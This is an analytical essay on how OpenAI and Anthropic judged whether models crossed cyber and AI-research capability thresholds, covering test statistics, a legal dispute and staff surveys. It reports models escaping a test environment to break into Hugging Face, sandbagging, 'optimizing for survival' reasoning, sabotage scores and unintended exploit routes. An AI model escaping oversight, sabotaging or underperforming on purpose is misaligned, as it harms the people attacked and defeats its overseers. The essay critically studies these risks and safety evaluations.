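The expert decided by hand whether each puzzle needed high-school, university or professional skills. For the two higher levels, OpenAI also required solutions to combine at least two steps and not come straight from a textbook. OpenAI didn't list the puzzles in the card, so outsiders can't check whether a few easy ones ended up in the professional set.

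The puzzle scoring may be more generous than "pass@12" suggests. Staff ran 16 attempts and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If this means they picked the best 12, a puzzle that the model solved in only one of 16 attempts would count as solved, whereas a random 12 would include that success only 75% of the time.

On CVE-Bench, staff wanted to know how often the model made mistakes on tasks that OpenAI's experts considered relatively straightforward, so they averaged the results of single attempts. They ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because they had trouble getting the other six to work on their systems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those 34. Its score on all 40 would have been 77% if it had failed the other six and 92% if it had solved them. GPT-5.2-Codex also took a 34-task version, so the omission probably doesn't distort the comparison between the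 two models, but it does matter if the pass mark is a fixed number.

The rule about refusals appears in the biology part of the card, though OpenAI worded it as applying to capability thresholds in general. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, did so for 30%. The score staff used to judge GPT-5.2 Thinking against a threshold could therefore have been up to 30 percentage points higher than the one in the published chart. The rule is cautious, and METR's guidelines also allow it, but it means readers don't see the scores that staff used.

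### Which test separated the two models

The puzzles didn't separate them. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional set, and OpenAI saw no material change in peak performance.

OpenAI's official reason for the earlier verdict was GPT-5.2-Codex's result on CVE-Bench. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that this result did not reach the threshold for potentially High ability, which requires sustained consistency. It called even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, "incompatible" with large-scale attacks. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed the results and agreed that the model was not consistent enough.

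GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% without passing, and GPT-5.3-Codex later scored 90% and passed. If OpenAI used the same numerical pass mark for both, it must be above 87% and no higher than 90%.

That is a very small gap for this test. With 34 tasks and three runs of each, each model had 102 runs. A score of 90% is about 92 successes and a score of 87% is about 89, so three runs separated the models. If every run is independent, the standard error of the difference is:

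√(0.90 × 0.10 / 102 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 102) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

The 3-point difference is about two-thirds of a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. To detect a true difference between 87% and 90% reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), OpenAI would have needed about 1,800 runs of each model, or more than 50 per task.

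The runs aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. This can make the uncertainty larger or smaller, depending on the question. If the 34 tasks are a sample of all the web flaws an attacker might meet, and the three runs of a task always have the same result, then there are only 34 observations and the standard error is closer to 8 points. If only these 34 tasks matter, the failures may be concentrated in a few hard ones and the rest add no noise. But even if all the failures of both models fell on the same six tasks, the difference between the models would be only about one standard error. OpenAI didn't publish results for each task, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly.

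The verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex looks even weaker under the standard that OpenAI used in February. Again assuming independent runs, a score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 94%. If the pass mark was between 87% and 90%, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.2-Codex's true rate was above it. OpenAI applied this precaution only to the later model, because it had three more successes.

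The Cyber Range shows a larger difference, but the test changed between the two releases. OpenAI started it in April 2025 with two scenarios, used 11 in December and added four more in February:

| Scenarios | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 used in December | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) | 10 (91%) |
| The 4 added in February | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 15 | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

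OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, below High, even though it scored 82% on the December version and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on the February version. If the pass mark had been 75% for both versions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed the December version and failed the February one. Staff have good reason to add harder scenarios, since models would otherwise soon saturate the test. But harder scenarios make a High rating less likely unless staff also lower the pass mark, and OpenAI hasn't published the mark for either version.

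GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. Two equally able models would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex is more capable. One of the five newly passed scenarios is more convincing, because GPT-5.3-Codex passed it without help, while earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them key information about the program they had to attack.

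The scenario that went the other way shows how much discretion staff had in scoring. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex got through it by a route that the designers did not intend. OpenAI recorded a pass and later closed the route. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex found an unintended route through a different scenario, about evading detection. This time staff closed the route, let the model try again and recorded a failure. If they had counted the first attempt, as they did in December, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 87%. If they had closed the older model's route and made it try again, it would have scored 47%, unless it had found another way through. OpenAI described the newer model's shortcuts as "realistic but unintended tradecraft", and their realism is a fairly good reason to count them in a test of hacking.

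The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, with mixed results. Compared with GPT-5.2-Codex, the new model did better on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly worse on finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%), and about the same on evasion (53% against 52%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI hadn't rated High, matched or beat the new model in all three. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, which is the closest of these tests to the first route in the definition of High.

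Irregular's numbers also depend on the set-up. In December it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks. The model scored 11 points lower in Irregular's February rerun, where the software and mix of tasks may have differed. The best outside evidence for a High rating came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new flaws in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours.

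OpenAI probably had good grounds for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the reason it gave was a weaker basis for treating GPT-5.2-Codex differently. Timing may also have mattered, because by February a High rating no longer meant a long delay. OpenAI was already "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in December, and it said the safeguards it launched in February had taken months of work.

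### The dispute over long-range autonomy

Most of those safeguards protect against misuse by users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked people who often used its riskier functions to verify their identity. OpenAI's framework also calls for misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model itself in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These matter most when a company uses a model heavily for its own work.

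The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days of the release that OpenAI had left them out and had thereby broken California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. The law lets large AI companies write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish them, follow them and not mislead the public about whether they comply. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Penalties could run into millions of dollars.

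OpenAI replied that its framework requires misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In a note in the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

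The idea behind OpenAI's reading is sensible, since a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is much less likely to escape or sabotage research than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI published the reading on the day it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release.

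The reading also made a safeguard depend on something OpenAI couldn't measure well. In its April 2025 framework revision, OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as a research category, an area that might pose severe risks but for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Ten months later it still had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and relied on proxies. The card names one, TerminalBench, but gives no score or pass mark for it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

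Parts of the same card make that judgement look doubtful. OpenAI introduced the model as able to take on long-running tasks, and it took the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI had seen the model make progress for tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, because OpenAI never specified how long a model must work autonomously to qualify.

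OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof in the two halves of the rating. It could not show that the model lacked the hacking ability in question, so it applied the safeguards. It also could not rule out the autonomy ability, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards out. Using the first standard for both would have required misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI did not have ready. It monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

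OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model was inclined to escape or sabotage research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. The model sometimes underperformed on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use. When Apollo told it to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These were short tasks in a simulated setting, so the results don't show that the model could sabotage real research without being caught, but they are a reason to take the missing safeguards more seriously.

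No official ruling on the complaint seems to have followed. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Five months later, an incident during OpenAI's own testing made it more urgent to settle what the framework required.

### The Hugging Face incident and the meaning of "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI models that staff were testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released with a High rating, and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

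Critics asked whether these models had reached Critical, the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

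Several experts thought the models had done this. Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that on a plain reading they had, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Calvin thought the research model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works.

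The wording gives OpenAI some room to disagree. Johnston himself pointed out that "all severity levels" might require the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The models broke into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and several other services, but these may not count as "many", and it isn't obvious that any of them were hardened in the sense the framework intends. The second route avoids the first two problems because it doesn't refer to severity or to "many" systems. The main question for that route is what the models had been told to do. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report.

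It is also unclear what counts as "a model". METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents (running copies of the models) took part in the attack. OpenAI had given the models a range of computing budgets, some far beyond what its customers can use. A single copy with an ordinary budget might not have managed it. But a threshold is supposed to describe what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, and the wording doesn't limit the number of copies or the budget. On that view, the incident was an unplanned but very thorough test of the models' full ability.

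When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer and said it was conducting a review. On 7 August it stated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, but it didn't explain how the incident had affected that assessment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the review, describes the research model as "highly capable" and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives it no rating. OpenAI wrote there that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems" if safeguards are insufficient. That description comes close to the first route to Critical, although OpenAI did not use the word.

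Under the framework, a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt further development of the model until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. This might have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had locked away its weights (the files that make up the model) and had never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already on sale and would have needed much stronger protections. The evidence for rating Sol Critical was weaker. According to OpenAI, Sol's agents reproduced one attack and copied some private data, while the research model drove the main break-in.

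OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. When it announced the pause in August, it described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It also pointed to Astra, its next model, which had taken no part in the incident.

### Why Astra was Critical

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how the company interprets the threshold when it decides a model has crossed it. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and less than four weeks later it concluded that Astra was Critical.

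Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Staff worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI gave no pass mark for any of this and wrote that the evidence "all together" had led to its conclusion.

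This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the wording of the threshold. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the first route to Critical requires "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also paraphrased the threshold loosely at the start of its announcement, leaving out "all severity levels" and changing "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", although it gave the full wording further down.

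If OpenAI had read the threshold that generously in July, there would have been a good case for rating the research model Critical too. OpenAI may still have applied one standard to both models, since a leading browser is probably a much harder target than the systems the research model broke into. But it hasn't published an explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so or applied a looser standard to Astra.

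The threshold also covers only what a model can do, although the models in the Hugging Face incident were dangerous partly because of what they were inclined to do. OpenAI later built a test of this inclination, in which models faced nearly impossible hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the model rated Critical, never did.

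### From a disputed safeguard to a lawsuit

The incident also reopened the February dispute. Models that work unaided for days seem to have long-range autonomy by any definition, so they needed misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's interpretation. Johnston asked Nolan where those safeguards were.

OpenAI partly answered this in its August review. It had monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests where the incident took place. The monitoring system in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had also seen early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. Separately, OpenAI reported in July that its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour in a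 model built to work alone for very long periods. Proxies like the ones OpenAI relied on in February may well have had the same weakness.

SB 53 was of little use here. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily.

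California opened a formal investigation anyway in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Because the case is about safeguards and public statements, a court could decide it without ruling on whether the models were Critical.

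## The staff survey behind the rating of Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a few runs of an automated test. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic had to rate Claude Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Anthropic judged whether the model could replace a junior researcher mainly by asking 16 of its employees.

The threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed it, the policy then in force required security against theft, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument about risk. The argument had to identify the main risks from a model that pursues goals of its own and explain how the company had contained them. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to write such an argument for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus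 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgments about this threshold. It prepared one for Opus 4.6.

The verdict therefore made little difference to the safeguards at launch. But later that month, in its first risk report under its rewritten policy, Anthropic used the same survey to support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". The survey mattered much more there, because Anthropic based the claim on the model's limited capabilities rather than on its safeguards.

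### Tests that the model had outgrown

Anthropic had built the tests to rule the threshold out. Each covers a skill that a junior researcher would need, so a model that failed them could not do the job. These are the main results that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6:

| Task | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
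| Making the training of a small language model faster | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21 to 22 at best |
| Building a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Small research projects like those Anthropic's staff do | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

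The model missed the last two marks. Anthropic estimates that the compiler would take a person about 40 hours, so it could have cited this failure as evidence that the model could not yet handle long projects. Instead, it chose not to rely on the automated tests at all and said it would probably drop them.

On the small research projects, Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, both just above the mark of 0.6 that the designer of the tests had set by judgement. Anthropic had meant the mark to be conservative. A score below it would rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and a score above it would mean the model needed closer scrutiny. If the designer had chosen 0.65, both models would have fallen below it, and Anthropic would have had a simple case that neither had reached the threshold.

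The coding result with the experimental scaffold is harder to dismiss. By Anthropic's estimate, a human expert would need 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. The model far exceeded that speedup with the experimental scaffold, after falling well short of it with the usual one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools limited performance more than the model itself did. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

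Besides the survey, Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but a new hire would have found straightforward. But it did not say how many, and it wrote that its determination rested "primarily" on the survey.

### Two surveys, three months apart

Anthropic had surveyed its staff about Opus 4.5 too, but there the survey supplemented the tests, which that model had only just passed. The company changed almost every part of the design between the two:

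| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 16, deliberately including people in general research and in infrastructure and maintenance |
| Preparation | More than two hours of testing each, with notes and transcripts | None described |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Could it become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools? |
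| Rule set in advance | Rule out if under half say yes and the median productivity boost is below 3 times | None |
| Reported verdict | 0 of 18 said yes, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 0 of 16 said yes, after five had first answered differently |

The new sample could push the result either way. Anthropic argued that its heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers could misrepresent research as a whole. It also admitted that people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it. The broader sample seems reasonable, since the threshold concerns a whole job across many kinds of research. Dropping the two hours of testing, if that is what happened, was a worse idea, because the people with the least experience of the model needed them most. Some of the experience that participants drew on was also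 not with the final version.

Five of the 16 participants (31%) first gave an answer other than "unlikely", less than the half that the November rule required. The median participant reported doing about twice as much work, below the rule's limit of three times. Had Anthropic kept that rule, which was set in advance, it could have left all five answers unchanged and still ruled the threshold out.

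The old rule was lax, but everyone knew what it was. If 8 of Anthropic's 18 heaviest users had thought the model could fully replace a junior colleague, the company would still have judged the model to be below the threshold on that part of the rule. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote only that it would "broadly expect" a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from staff across most or all kinds of work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered how many people would have had to say yes to force Anthropic to act, and whether it was more than one.

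### What the questionnaire looked like

Most of what outsiders know about the questionnaire comes from METR. Anthropic gave METR the questions in private correspondence, and METR described them in two versions of a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. The first version covers the risk report as Anthropic originally published it. The second, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

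The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is AI Safety Level 4, Anthropic's name at the time for the level above the one it applied to the model. In the first line, Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its "main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The most important question was in a table that Anthropic had labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

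METR thought it was fair to tell people what the survey was for, but it also thought the title and first line could make them somewhat more likely to give answers that kept the model below the threshold. It thought the table's label might anchor them in the same direction, since the label contained the answer Anthropic expected. METR classed these as minor issues, which seems about right, because nobody has measured how much the wording changed the answers, and technical staff at Anthropic would have known what was at stake anyway.

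METR was more worried about the range of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the idea was absurd had to pick the same answer as someone who put the chance just under 50%.

If all 16 participants privately put the chance at 40%, they would all pick "unlikely", and Anthropic could accurately report that none of them thought the model would probably qualify. The report would be identical if they had all put the chance at 1%. Estimates of 1% would give Anthropic good grounds for ruling the threshold out, while estimates of 40% would be a warning that the model might well be three months of ordinary engineering away from doing a junior colleague's job.

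Mowshowitz objects to the question on the same grounds. He argues that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold should conclude that the stronger safeguards already apply, because a company has to rule that possibility out, not merely think it unlikely. Anthropic had used a similar standard when it rated Claude Opus 4 on biology. A survey with a 50% cut-off applies the opposite standard, because it tests whether staff think the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold.

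In Anthropic's defence, it asked participants what the model could become after three months of work on the tools around it, rather than what it could do that day. A participant could give a 40% chance of the first and a much lower chance of the second. But elicitation is supposed to reveal what a model can do with good tools, and results with the experimental scaffold had just shown how much difference tools could make.

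METR recommends a simple fix, either adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write down a percentage.

### The five people who first answered differently

Of the 16 participants, 11 first answered that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area, even after three months of improvements. Three thought it likely with such improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

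Anthropic then contacted those last five individually. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some doubted the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help, and others reported gaining very little from it. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-ups amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, but Anthropic's account of the follow-ups gave it no reason to expect strong pressure. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, so it could not rule out pressure. Survey researchers normally check contradictory answers, and Anthropic disclosed both the first answers and the follow-ups when it released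 the model.

Anthropic followed up only on answers that pointed towards danger, so it could correct mistakes in those answers but not in the reassuring ones. This is a problem even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose that 4 of the 16 really think the model qualifies and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three of the 4 then answer yes, as do 3 of the 12. If the company talks only to those six, the three who misread the question switch to no, and the count of yes answers falls to three. If it talks to all 16, it also finds the person who mistakenly answered no, and the count is four.

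One of the five never directly answered the corrected question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means the survey had no valid answer from that person. Anthropic still wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

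The summary became simpler between the system card and the risk report. The card showed that the first answers had split 11, 3 and 2. The table in the risk report showed only that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although Anthropic referred readers to the card for more.

According to METR, the survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, and Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it summarised the survey in the risk report. METR considered this a minor issue, but it may have mattered more than that. In the system card, Anthropic mentioned that some of the same participants thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". So at least some staff seem to have said no to modest improvements and yes to powerful ones. It isn't obvious whether an experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's best result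 counts as modest or powerful. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone who gave an opinion had known about that scaffold.

### What zero out of 16 can show

Set aside the wording and the missing answer, and suppose that 16 people really did say no. Statistics can then put a limit on how many of their colleagues might have said yes. If a share q of all similar staff would say yes, and Anthropic had picked its 16 participants from them at random, the chance that none of the 16 says yes is:

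(1 − q)^16

This chance falls as q rises, and it reaches 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. So with 95% confidence, up to 17% of similar staff might have said yes. If only 15 people answered, the limit is 18%, so the missing answer hardly matters.

The five changed answers matter much more. With five yeses out of 16, the same kind of limit is about 55%, so the first answers were compatible with a majority of similar staff believing that the model could do the job. The follow-ups may have been entirely justified, but they lowered the limit to 17% and affected the result more than anything in the original answers.

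A larger survey would narrow this range. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, which suggests a bigger sample is practical. If none of 349 people had said yes, the limit would be just under 1%.

The 17% is a limit on the share of staff who think the model has the ability. Neither it nor the other figures give the probability that the model does, because staff could be wrong. If Anthropic had asked every researcher it employs and all of them had said no, the share would be exactly zero, yet they could all have been mistaken for the same reason, such as not having tried the better scaffold. Conversely, 17% of staff could say yes and be right about their own work even if the model couldn't do most other people's work.

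The two worked examples describe separate problems. Surveying more staff would give a better estimate of how many think the model will probably qualify, but asking 349 people would not help if each of them privately thought the chance was 40% and had to tick the same box. Of the two improvements METR suggests, allowing more precise answers would improve the verdict more than enlarging the sample.

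### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

Participants also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice as much work done, and the mean was 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer accounts for much of the difference between the mean and the median.

For Opus 4.5, the median had also been 100%, and the mean 220%. The earlier participants were mostly heavy users, and Anthropic attributes the more modest figures for Opus 4.6 to the change of sample, so they don't show that the newer model helped less. None of the 16 thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the previous one.

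The participants' comments were probably more informative than the percentages, because they gave reasons that other people can examine. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and sometimes it finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some human guidance. But it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases, had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new, and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs.

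METR doubts that people can judge such things accurately, and a trial it published in July 2025 supports that doubt. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

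The models in that trial are now very old, and the slowdown may no longer hold. In February 2026, METR reported on a second round. Programmers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The update weakens the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down, but it gives no reason to think that people have become better at judging the effect.

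The programmers in the first trial thought AI helped them more than it did. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, they overrate the model, and the case that it falls below the threshold is stronger than their answers indicate. METR's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt the survey's precision, but not to suspect that the survey made the model look safer than it was.

The main question was also harder than the one in the trial, because participants had to predict what a model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. METR is especially sceptical that people can do this for a model they haven't used much. It recommends that future surveys describe what access participants had and for how long.

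### Why METR agreed with the verdict anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. But it did not think Anthropic had shown this. If METR had seen only the evidence in the original risk report, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

Its confidence came largely from other evidence. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months by the time of the assessment without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. Anthropic also privately gave METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found that this private evidence meaningfully supported a lower risk estimate, but not enough to make the outside evidence unnecessary.

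Some of the strongest evidence came after February, as months of public use passed without such a report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive could not have known that would happen, but they could have asked for more detailed survey answers, and they could have seen the private evidence. Their verdict turned out to be right, but that is weak evidence that the same process would have caught a model that had crossed the threshold.

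METR also found two gaps in the argument that even a perfect survey would not have closed. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, reasoning that it understands AI research best. METR thinks models will probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence from several sciences.

The second gap is more serious. Anthropic argued that a model that can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously without full automation, if a model did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. Even if all 16 participants had been certain that the model could not replace a junior colleague, their answers would not have addressed this possibility. METR therefore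 marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low, although it agreed with the overall conclusion.

Anthropic's own descriptions of how close the model was also varied. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model was in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold. In the body of the risk report, it wrote that the model was not at, "or very close to", the point of fully automating research in key fields, but in the summary it wrote that the model was "far from" that point. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the system card was about one junior researcher and the risk report was about all the work needed to advance whole fields, which is a much higher bar. But the survey covered only the junior researcher, and someone who read only the summary would not have learned that Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the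 model met even that lower bar.

Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz reports that Peter Barnett, who wrote *Declare and Justify* with Thiergart, called the reliance on the survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Mowshowitz agreed about the spirit of the commitments but still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under its existing safeguards. He accepted that the model was close to the threshold but had not reached it, partly because he found the automated tests more informative than Anthropic did. The model scored only slightly above the cutoff on several of them and below it on others. He worried mainly that the same process would not reliably give the right answer for the next model.

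### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and both versions of its assessment on 27 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by explaining that one participant had never directly answered the main question and by restoring the word "modest", so it removed those two points from the second version. That version kept the larger objections, which concerned the survey itself and the argument Anthropic had built on it. METR advised readers to use the original version.

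By then Anthropic had run its next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview, and described it in that model's system card in April. This time 18 people took part. One thought that the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of getting one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would go down after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had in February, but it reported the answers without holding one.

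This was more open than reporting zero, and it made the earlier result look less solid. Five of 18 people (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance, compared with five of 16 (31%) who first gave Opus 4.6 a rating above "unlikely". Yet Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. With the standard scaffold, it made the low-level code 399 times faster, against 190 times for Opus 4.6, and it beat the human mark on the hard forecasting task that Opus 4.6 had failed. The comparison is rough because the samples and the exact questions may have differed. But a survey that gives about the same result for two models so different in capability is not much use for telling when one of them passes a threshold.

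Anthropic concluded that the results were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement for a junior researcher. Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that this was obviously true and the wrong thing to ask. A commenter restated his point as saying that Anthropic should ask whether the results rule out the model *being* such a replacement, and they don't seem to. This is the same disagreement as the one about the 50% cut-off.

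Anthropic also stopped basing the verdict mainly on the survey. Its main reason for placing Mythos Preview below the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement personally, after talking to employees and watching how research was going. By then the threshold had changed to also cover a dramatic speed-up of AI progress without full automation, the possibility METR had raised.

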